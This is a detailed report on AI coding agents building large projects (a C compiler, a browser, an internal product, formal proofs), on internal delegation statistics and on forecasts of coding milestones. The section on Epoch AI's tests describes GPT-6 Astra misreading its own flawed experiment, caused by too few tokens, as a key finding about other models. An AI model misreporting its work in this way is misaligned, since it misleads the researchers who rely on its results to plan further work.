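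A single agent can't avoid briefing entirely, though, because it has to summarize its work for itself whenever its context window fills up. Every *SWE-Marathon* run that relied on such a summary failed, which suggests that agents may be as bad at this as they are at briefing each other. A single agent does avoid the problems that arise when agents work at the same time, such as two of them changing the same file.

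A very large project might need a team mainly to save time. If a project had twenty parts and each took as long as MirrorCode's 19-day run, writing them one after another would take more than a year, and few customers would wait that long. Teams of agents have already built some of the projects that AI companies use as showcases.

An evaluator could test whether a team can finish projects that one agent can't by having the same model attempt the same large projects alone and with sub-agents, with the same number of tokens and a deadline long enough for either. Claude Code's results on LoopsBench are the closest to such a test. With sub-agents, it completed every task it had completed alone, plus four more. But it also used 40% more tokens, and if sub-agents made no difference, all four differing results would still favor the same setup one time in eight.

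Until there is better evidence, a yardstick should score the finished project and report the number of agents, the tokens used and the elapsed time alongside the score. It should also record who divided the work, because an engineer who splits a project into well-chosen parts and writes the interfaces between them has already done much of the coordination. Li and colleagues left the division to the agents, while Khatua and colleagues did it themselves.

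## What have agents built outside benchmarks, and how much did people help?

AI companies have published accounts of agents writing a compiler, a web browser and computer-checked proofs that run to millions of lines. Most of these projects lasted days or weeks, far longer than a benchmark usually allows, and the people in charge could change the set-up when the agents got stuck. The results are impressive, but it is hard to tell how much credit the agents deserve.

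| Project | Size | Time | Agents | What people supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web browser (Cursor, January 2026) | Over a million lines | One week | Hundreds at a time | A scaffold for planning, assigning and judging the work |
| C compiler (Anthropic, February 2026) | 100,000 lines | Two weeks | 16 | Tests, a reference compiler and some of the design |
| Internal product (OpenAI, February 2026) | About a million lines | Five months | Many separate runs | Goals, architecture, feedback and clean-up |
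| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom Math, October 2026) | 43.1 million lines | 24 days | Dozens | A plan of the proof and direction by staff |
| Second formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic, November 2026) | About 1.9 million lines | 28.7 hours | 1,000 | 60 statements, the definitions and 47 proved lemmas |

### A compiler by sixteen agents

In February 2026 Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, described setting 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a C compiler that had to be able to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. When a copy's session ended, the scaffold started another with the same instructions, and the project took nearly 2,000 sessions. No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a job by adding a text file with the job's name to the shared code, and if another agent had already claimed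 it, the version-control system forced the second agent to choose a different job.

The project cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents per line. The agents wrote 140 million tokens, but the finished compiler contains about one million, assuming ten tokens per line. Nearly all the output was therefore reasoning, commands and code that isn't in the final version.

The compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it can't build every program, and GCC, the standard free compiler, produces more efficient code even with its optimisations switched off. Carlini's compiler also has to call GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on a PC, because its own version of that code takes up over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, the tools that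 turn a compiler's output into a program that runs, were still unreliable, so the demonstration used GCC's. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking features that had worked.

Carlini worked mostly on tests and feedback, which involved finding good test suites, writing scripts to build open-source programs, watching for mistakes and designing new tests to catch them. Late in the project, the agents began breaking old features, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop new code from breaking them. Carlini also specified parts of the compiler's design, assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and asked another to criticise the structure.

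Carlini's most important intervention came when the agents started compiling the Linux kernel. Until then they had worked on separate failing tests or separate programs. The kernel was a single job, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. The agents hadn't solved this coordination problem themselves, so Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the bug had to involve the selected files, so each agent could work on a different bug. This method depended on having a working C compiler to compare against, and a team building something new would have no such reference.

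Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarises Chris Lattner's review of the code. Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, was generally impressed. One of the points Willison took from the review is that AI coding automates implementation, so design and stewardship become more important. Carlini's account fits this quite well, except that the agents also did some of the design.

### A browser that "kind of works"

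In January Michael Truell, the chief executive of Cursor, announced that agents had built a web browser while running for a week without human intervention. He wrote that it "kind of works", and the post drew over six million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Browsers are among the most complicated programs, and the programmer Simon Willison had recently predicted that somebody would build one mostly with AI by 2029.

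Planning agents divided the work into tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the browser was finished. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's figure of trillions of tokens. The compiler took about 2.1 billion, so the browser used hundreds of times as many tokens for perhaps ten times as many lines.

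Programmers disagreed about how much this proved. Some who opened the code soon after the announcement found failing automatic builds and no instructions for building the browser, though Cursor later added instructions. When the browser ran, it had obvious faults. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) quotes Willison's description of a garbled tab title and a Google home page that looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon.

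The claim about human help also became a little weaker. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, written for Cursor, says that agents made "the vast majority" of the changes and that the company never intended the browser for outside use. Cursor's engineers had first spent time making the system stable enough to run for a week. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* explains that models had failed "in predictable ways" on long tasks until the company's engineers built a custom scaffold.

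Truell's description, "kind of works", seems about right. The agents produced something recognisable as a browser, but nobody could have used it in place of their own. Browser makers share a large set of conformance tests, and the percentage it passed would have been more informative than a picture of one page.

### A product with no handwritten code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a team at OpenAI built without writing any code by hand. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025, and Codex wrote everything in it, including the tests and documentation. Within five months the product had hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers. It is the only software in the table that people use for their work.

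Three engineers ran the project at first, and the team later grew to seven. They set priorities, divided large goals into smaller jobs, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the results. They didn't have to review every pull request and gradually left most reviewing to other agents. Some runs lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept. Early progress was slow, which Lopopolo attributes to missing tools and structure. When an agent failed, the engineers asked what it lacked and had Codex add it to the repository.

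The team enforced a strict architecture from early on. Code in each business area had to fit into fixed layers, and automatic checks rejected any dependency in the wrong direction. Such a check would have caught the booking screen that read the veterinary clinics' database directly. Even so, Codex copied bad patterns already in the code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up after it. They then wrote their standards down as rules and had agents look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute. Lopopolo admits that nobody on the team knows how well a codebase written wholly by agents will stay coherent over years.

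The million-line count probably makes the product look a good deal bigger than it is. The team estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Three to seven engineers over five months come to 15 to 35 person-months, so if the estimate refers to labour, the same product would have taken 150 to 350 person-months without agents. By the COCOMO formula, that much effort on an average project would yield only about 36,000 to 77,000 lines. The gap is partly because the million includes documentation and internal tools, but agents also write long code.

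Another article called *Harness Engineering*, on programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a harness as an attempt to make explicit what experienced developers bring to a project. That seems to describe OpenAI's layers and rules well. An engineer who writes such a rule helps every later run, but nobody would count that help as an intervention in any of them.

### Proofs with millions of lines

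Some of the largest things agents have written are mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Rewriting a proof this way is called formalising it. In September 2026, after 11 days of work, one researcher and dozens of agents at Anthropic finished the first complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The solution was Prove2Me, a platform that records how each statement depends on smaller ones and which statements are ready to prove.

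In November Anthropic repeated the proof with an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct the work. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which used an ordinary shared database to claim jobs and exchange notes. The agents used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the earlier proof. The output alone would cost about $80,000 at the price of $40 per million output tokens listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

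People prepared a good deal for this second run. They gave the agents the final theorem, 59 intermediate statements to prove, all the definitions those statements use, and 47 lemmas (smaller results) from the September proof. Choosing the intermediate statements is much of the design work, so supplying them is rather like giving a programming team the interfaces of all its modules. Anthropic's engineers also had to rebuild the hardware set-up. With 100 agents on one machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

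The second proof is about 1.9 million lines long, compared with 13 million for the first. Both prove the same theorem, so line counts can differ by a factor of seven even when the finished work does the same job.

In October, the company Axiom Math took on a longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff and agents found many errors in those articles, most of them minor, and had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places. The work was more than transcription, because one published argument had a flaw serious enough that the proof had to take another route.

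Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and publish the initial plan they gave the agents. If all 31 had worked full-time for the 24 days, they would have put in about 25 person-months, not counting the time Axiom had already spent on its tools. That would be very little human work for a proof of this length, but the agents still had help from people.

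A formal proof is easier to assemble than most software of its size. The rest of the proof relies only on a lemma's statement, not on how it was proved, which makes a lemma close to Parnas's ideal module. If every file passes the checker, the parts fit together, whereas a booking system can compile and still send every reminder an hour late. The theorem also stays the same while the agents work on it.

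Producing work that others can reuse is a harder test. In November Axiom published a formal version, about 16 million lines long, of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents it as a library from which mathematicians and agents can import definitions and results into new proofs. The structure and choice of definitions in such a library matter as much as correctness. A few weeks earlier, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) had warned in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that formalising everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage if done badly. They support large-scale formalisation but want it coordinated. The next few years of use should show whether other people can build on what the agents wrote.

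### What success stories leave out

Companies mostly publish the projects that worked. If a company tries ten large projects, each with a 20% chance of success, it has an 89% chance of having at least one success to announce. Readers who see only that announcement would think the agents are far more reliable than they are.

This problem affects Carlini's compiler less than most projects, because Carlini had set the same task for earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any real large project. Giving each new model the same task, chosen in advance, is close to running a benchmark, though one with a single task.

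Most of the projects also reproduce something that exists. Compilers and browsers have published standards and thousands of ready-made tests, which Willison calls the "cheat code" for building a browser. The theorems already had proofs. OpenAI's internal product is the exception, and it is also the project where people set goals, gave feedback and cleaned up week after week. We would expect this pattern if agents depend on people mainly to decide what to build and to notice when it's wrong, though with so few cases it could be a coincidence.

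The accounts are also imprecise about how much people helped. Carlini and Lopopolo both describe many occasions when people changed the set-up because agents were stuck, but neither says how many hours this took. Comparing their projects would require those hours and the number of abandoned attempts.

Newer claims can be even harder to assess. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 helped its engineers "complete otherwise-infeasible software migrations", but "helped" could mean anything from answering questions to writing nearly all of the code. Moving a working system to new technology is closer to ordinary programming than writing a compiler is, and such a project could be excellent evidence if we knew how much of the work the model did.

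### Delegated work inside AI companies

Figures on routine work include the failures. In OpenAI's data on the tasks its researchers delegate, the share that agents finished without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026 for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%.

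People still intervene in many of the longer tasks. OpenAI's September report found at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks from the preceding six months that were estimated to take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier estimated the task lengths and judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI changed its method for the November figures, so the two reports aren't exactly comparable.

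Researchers may also have learned what to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned of this. In OpenAI's results, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If a company had only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from a fifth of the total to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. Better delegation could therefore explain some of the rise since March, though probably not a near tripling on the longest tasks.

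Choice of task may also explain why agents do better than expected on longer tasks, since researchers perhaps hand over a long task only when it looks suitable. Agents finished 46% of three-hour tasks and 35% of tasks in the band around six hours. If the risk of failure were the same for each hour of a task, they would have finished only 21% of six-hour tasks.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. A high share of AI-written code therefore doesn't mean that agents worked without help.

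Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The three companies count such different things that nobody can rank them from these numbers.

| Company | Share | What counts | Out of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, October | 46% and 35% | The agent finished with no intervention | Delegated tasks of 2–4 and 4–8 hours |
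| Google, October | About 12% | Nobody had to steer or contribute | Code changes |
| Anthropic, August | 26% | Claude led the task under supervision | AI research and development, weighted by human working time |

An agent that needs one correction during a six-hour task fails by OpenAI's measure but may well have led the task by Anthropic's. However, Anthropic's total includes work that nobody would think of giving to an agent, which lowers its percentage. Its index has grown strikingly from below 1% in February, but Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind it.

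OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. In October, each researcher ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, though, and long running times can include a lot of wasted work. In interviews, researchers still complained about agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra that came up in the interviews, although Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

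### Why do internal horizons look so short?

The writer Ramez Naam argues that such data show the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. Naam compares the companies' internal horizons with an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest models in early September, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times as long as Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models on both sides, so using the strongest available models instead of each company's own makes the ratios about four times as large.

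OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If 46% applies to three-hour tasks and 35% to six-hour tasks, a logistic curve through both points has a β of about 0.66 and a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 17 minutes, not far from Naam's 12, so the very short horizon isn't just a result of how Naam calculated it. But the gap is much smaller at a 50% success rate, where METR's best public figure of 27 hours is 11 or 12 times as long as the horizon from this curve.

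Critics have objected that Naam's benchmark figures were converted from Epoch AI's capabilities index into METR horizons, not measured directly. The objection has some force because Naam's extrapolation gives nearly 27 hours at 80% success, while METR's 27 hours is for 50% success, and 80% horizons are normally several times shorter than 50% horizons. METR's use of new, harder tasks may explain some of the difference, but part of the gap Naam describes could be between the extrapolation and METR's own tests.

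An employee might ask an agent to do something impossible, such as fixing a fault that doesn't exist or using data that the agent can't open. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. On a curve with a β of 0.66, this makes the 80% horizon about eight times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.7 times shorter. An 80% horizon measured on real work is therefore extremely sensitive to impossible requests, which benchmark designers try to remove.

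The human hours may also be measured differently. METR's times come from people new to the code, who were several times slower than its own engineers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an experienced colleague would need, a task it rates at three hours could take 15 hours by METR's measure. A fivefold difference in speed, with 15% of tasks impossible, would produce a ratio of about 40 at 80% success even if the agents were equally good in both settings. Nobody has published a measurement of either effect at OpenAI, so this only shows that ordinary differences in method could produce a ratio that large.

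Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. A fixed error in the units can't explain this, but the selection of tasks might. If researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work of the same length, the measured success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. The rate could also overstate their ability, because researchers don't delegate tasks that they expect an agent to fail. OpenAI could check for these effects by giving each new model the same sample of old requests.

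Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam lacks the comparable data to rule this out, and criticises Anthropic for publishing less detail than OpenAI.

Naam is right that nobody should read a 27-hour benchmark horizon as the length of job an employee can safely hand over. The ratio of 33 is much less reliable as an estimate of the gap between benchmark results and practical use. Carlini's agents could fail thousands of times and still finish the compiler because they could see each failure in the test results, but a researcher who delegates an afternoon's work seldom has a test suite for it.

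### Work that people have to judge

When no test exists, someone has to read the result. METR's staff read the AI evaluations that models designed for them and found none useful. Expert judgment is slow, and because it is partly a matter of taste, its results will always be less precise than a pass rate.

Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong and colleagues graded the output by the standards that staff apply to each other, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reached 65% in October, which the researchers count as failure because they would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work. The remaining 35% may also be harder. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

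GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. No crash or failed test exposed the mistake. It would have been especially harmful in a project of several months, where other people might have planned the next experiments around that finding.

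Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required learning a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after being given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. But it could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so the researchers dropped basic charts from the test and now partly automate making them in their daily work.

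In the November round, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but Hong found that on research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious weakness in an agent that must decide for itself when a project is finished.

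## How have forecasters used software projects, and how did they fare?

Some forecasters name a program and predict when AI will be able to write it. Others extend the trend in the length of tasks that agents can complete. A named program is easy to picture, but people can argue for years about whether an agent has really written it. Forecasters who extend the trend can predict a specific month, but only if they assume that agents will keep improving at the same rate on tasks far longer than anyone has tested.

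### Ten thousand lines without a bug

In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising language models, challenged Elon Musk to a bet on what AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One of the tasks is to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a plain-language description or conversations with a non-expert user, and merely combining existing libraries doesn't count (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022).

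The same task is one of ten in a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms Marcus and Brundage set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. Brundage staked $20,000 against $2,000, so he would expect to make money only if he thought his chance of winning was more than about 91%. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in January 2025. Three of the tasks call for a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI fails two of those, Brundage wins only if it does all the other tasks, including the code task.

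Taken literally, "bug-free" is an extremely high standard. If bugs occur at random,

chance of no bugs = e^(−expected number of bugs)

An agent that leaves one bug per 1,000 lines would leave an average of ten in a 10,000-line program, and would write a bug-free one about once in 22,000 attempts. At one bug per 10,000 lines, it would succeed 37% of the time. If "reliably" means nine times out of ten, it can leave at most about one bug per 95,000 lines. No ordinary test suite could confirm that it had succeeded, because tests find only the bugs somebody thought to look for.

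The creator of one prediction market, *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, added "reasonably" because they considered "bug-free" silly and untestable. Traders put the chance at 80% in July 2025. Marcus and Brundage instead rely on a panel of judges with broad discretion. The judges must decide whether the task is technically feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried it. Carlini's compiler cost $20,000. The code task has no precise pass mark, but after an objection Marcus and Brundage added one to another of the ten tasks, turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. An AI should manage 20 papers out of 20.

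By December 2026 agents had written programs far longer than 10,000 lines, but nobody had shown that these met Marcus's wording. The best copies of gotree failed only one of 2,001 tests, but the agents could consult the original program, whereas Marcus asks for a description in words. Agents that did work from written descriptions, in SWE-Marathon-Ext, left serious bugs such as double bookings. A lenient judge could still count the task as done, because professional programmers write bugs too, but a strict judge could refuse even in 2029.

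### A payment site and a superhuman coder

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues estimated when AI would reach various milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers' combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that AI could autonomously build a payment processing site from scratch by 2028. The journal version, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, describes the milestones as "feasible for AI", so the forecast could come true even if no company put such a site into use.

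Agents can very likely already build a site that accepts a card number, charges it and shows a receipt. If that is enough, agents reached the milestone early. But a business would also want the site to charge each customer once, handle refunds and resist fraud. Agents' copies of Shopify often sold the last item in stock twice, which suggests that agents don't yet meet this standard reliably. The phrase "from scratch" is also unclear, since most real payment sites pass card details to an outside company.

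The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes a milestone based on a level of coding ability rather than a single program. Its "superhuman coder", which arrives in 2027 in the scenario, can do the coding work of the best engineer at an AI company, but much faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's timeline, had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

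The AI Futures Project now forecasts a slightly weaker milestone, the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition avoids arguments about bugs and lines of code, but no company will ever face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess what its managers would prefer. No AI seems to have reached either milestone. At Google DeepMind, for example, most code changes still needed a person's help in October.

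### Did forecasters expect too little?

In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year, agents would complete software tasks that take a person 24 hours about half the time. The 20th and 80th percentiles of the forecast were about 15 and 40 hours. The length of task that agents could complete half the time had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end, and Cotra added a few hours in case the faster recent trend continued. Weeks later METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. In March Cotra withdrew the forecast as much too low and guessed over 100 hours instead.

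So far the January forecast looks more accurate than the correction, because the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is close to that forecast's median. But METR had changed its tasks by then, and Cotra's second guess was about tasks like the old ones. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 27 hours in November implies about four hours for the best models of February, a third of the 12 hours METR had measured. Either the new tasks are harder for their length or the 12-hour measurement was too high, so the comparison isn't fair to either forecast.

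Other forecasters were clearly too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took six to 18.

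Two of the predictions were about programming. Most members of a forecasting panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than every group's average, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

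Todd traces many of these misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters did the same, their misses are largely one mistake repeated on several benchmarks, which makes them weaker evidence that forecasters always underestimate progress. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly about right. They were 20 percentage points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, but fairly close on SWE-bench Verified and almost exact on two others.

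Some forecasts of AI progress were too fast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 had just reached two hours and 17 minutes. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the fastest curve in *AI 2027* showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 managed 25 minutes. The commenter took this as strong evidence against the curve. Models then passed three hours in April 2026, so the curve was too fast by months rather than years. By August, the *AI 2027* team estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed the scenario described.

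Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. For a question about AI's rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half could be right.

Almost all scored forecasts concern benchmarks, revenue or other published figures. Far fewer cover whole software projects, partly because nobody can agree on when to mark a prediction like Marcus's right or wrong.

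### From 27 hours to a person-year

If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the wait for any longer horizon is

months = doubling time × log2(target / 27 hours)

A time horizon of 27 hours must double 2.6 times to reach a person-month of 167 hours. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take about 9.5 months, until September 2027. Reaching a person-year of 2,000 hours would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, until the autumn of 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the dates would be the middle of 2028 and the middle of 2030.

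These dates are for 50% success on benchmark tasks. The table adds two stricter requirements. The 80% horizon has usually been four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so the second row assumes a fivefold difference. The third row assumes that agents manage tasks only a tenth as long in real work as in benchmarks.

| Requirement | Person-month, 3.6-month doubling | Person-month, 7-month doubling | Person-year, 3.6-month doubling | Person-year, 7-month doubling |
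| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% success on benchmark tasks | 9.5 months | 18 months | 22 months | 43 months |
| 80% success on benchmark tasks | 18 months | 35 months | 31 months | 60 months |
| 50% success on real work | 21 months | 42 months | 34 months | 67 months |
| 80% success on real work | 30 months | 58 months | 43 months | 83 months |

At the fast rate, a tenfold gap adds only a year of delay. The 33-fold gap that Naam calculated from OpenAI's data would add about 18 months. These estimates hold only if the gap stays the same, and Naam argues that it is growing. If horizons double more slowly in real work than in benchmarks, the delay gets longer the further ahead one looks.

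Errors in the starting point affect the forecast dates less than errors in the growth rate. If every horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, the dates move by just over four months at the fast rate of 3.6 months per doubling. Changing that rate to seven months per doubling delays the date for a person-year horizon by 21 months.

The calculation is also a poor guide to program size. By the COCOMO formula, an average 10,000-line project takes 37 person-months, or about 5,600 hours. Even at the fast rate, agents would not reach a 50% horizon that long until early 2029. But by June 2026 they had already rebuilt programs of more than 10,000 lines, with the original programs to consult. To convert a time horizon into lines of code, a forecaster has to state how complete the specification is. Cotra similarly noted in March that agents already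 seemed to have horizons of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified projects, such as a browser or a C compiler.

### Will projects lag behind the trend or run ahead of it?

Projects could lag because, as Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Success is both ill-defined and slow to confirm for a program that has to stay useful for years. In a long project, agents also have to build on their own earlier mistakes, which hurt them badly in ChainSWE.

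The trend may slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 post, attributes the fast growth since 2024 to a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning. Once that spending makes up a large share of a company's computing budget, the company can't keep multiplying it, so the post forecasts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026 METR had found no slowdown. Readers of the post also noted that the 80% horizon seemed to have already returned to its older, slower growth, but the 80% horizon of three hours that models reached in April is evidence against that.

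Cotra makes the best argument that agents could complete large projects sooner than expected, which is that long jobs are easier to divide than short ones. Two people can't usefully work together on debugging one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide. A month's work on an online shop can be split among several people, with one writing the checkout and another the stock records, and managers nearly always break up projects that take years. Very few year-long jobs are therefore single tasks in the way that fixing a simple bug is.

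If every large project were just a collection of shorter tasks, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. If "consistently" means 80% of the time, agents would reach that point in about 14 months at the fast rate. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and patient, so they could keep far more detailed plans and records than a human team would.

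One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring a task by the calendar days a large team would need instead of the hours one person would need. Suppose ten people could finish a 2,000-hour project in six weeks, or 240 working hours. Short tasks take a team about as long as they take one person, so the 27-hour starting point would change little. At the fast rate, agents would reach a 240-hour horizon in about 11 months, half the time it would take them to reach 2,000 hours.

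This argument depends on agents being good at dividing work and recombining it, and most of the evidence so far suggests they aren't. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, using sub-agents made two of the three coding agents worse overall. Even so, agents seem likely to stay ahead of the trend on projects with exact specifications and thorough tests. The case for a lag is stronger for projects where someone has to keep working out what the program should do.

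### How the AI Futures Project sets its dates

To forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, the AI Futures Project originally chose the METR time horizon that such an AI would need and calculated when models would reach it. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had huge weaknesses. It is unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, which can change the forecast date a great deal.

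They now give the most weight to uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. In the simple version of their model,

months = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These estimates imply 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model also uses AI companies' revenue and accounts for AI speeding up its own development.

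The date depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows. In April, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4, which would bring the date forward to the autumn of 2027. A METR trial found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, and the lowest figure would delay the date until 2030. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The trial probably underestimated it, because the developers and tasks it lost were ones where AI was expected to help. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long any one task took.

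The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. A few months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

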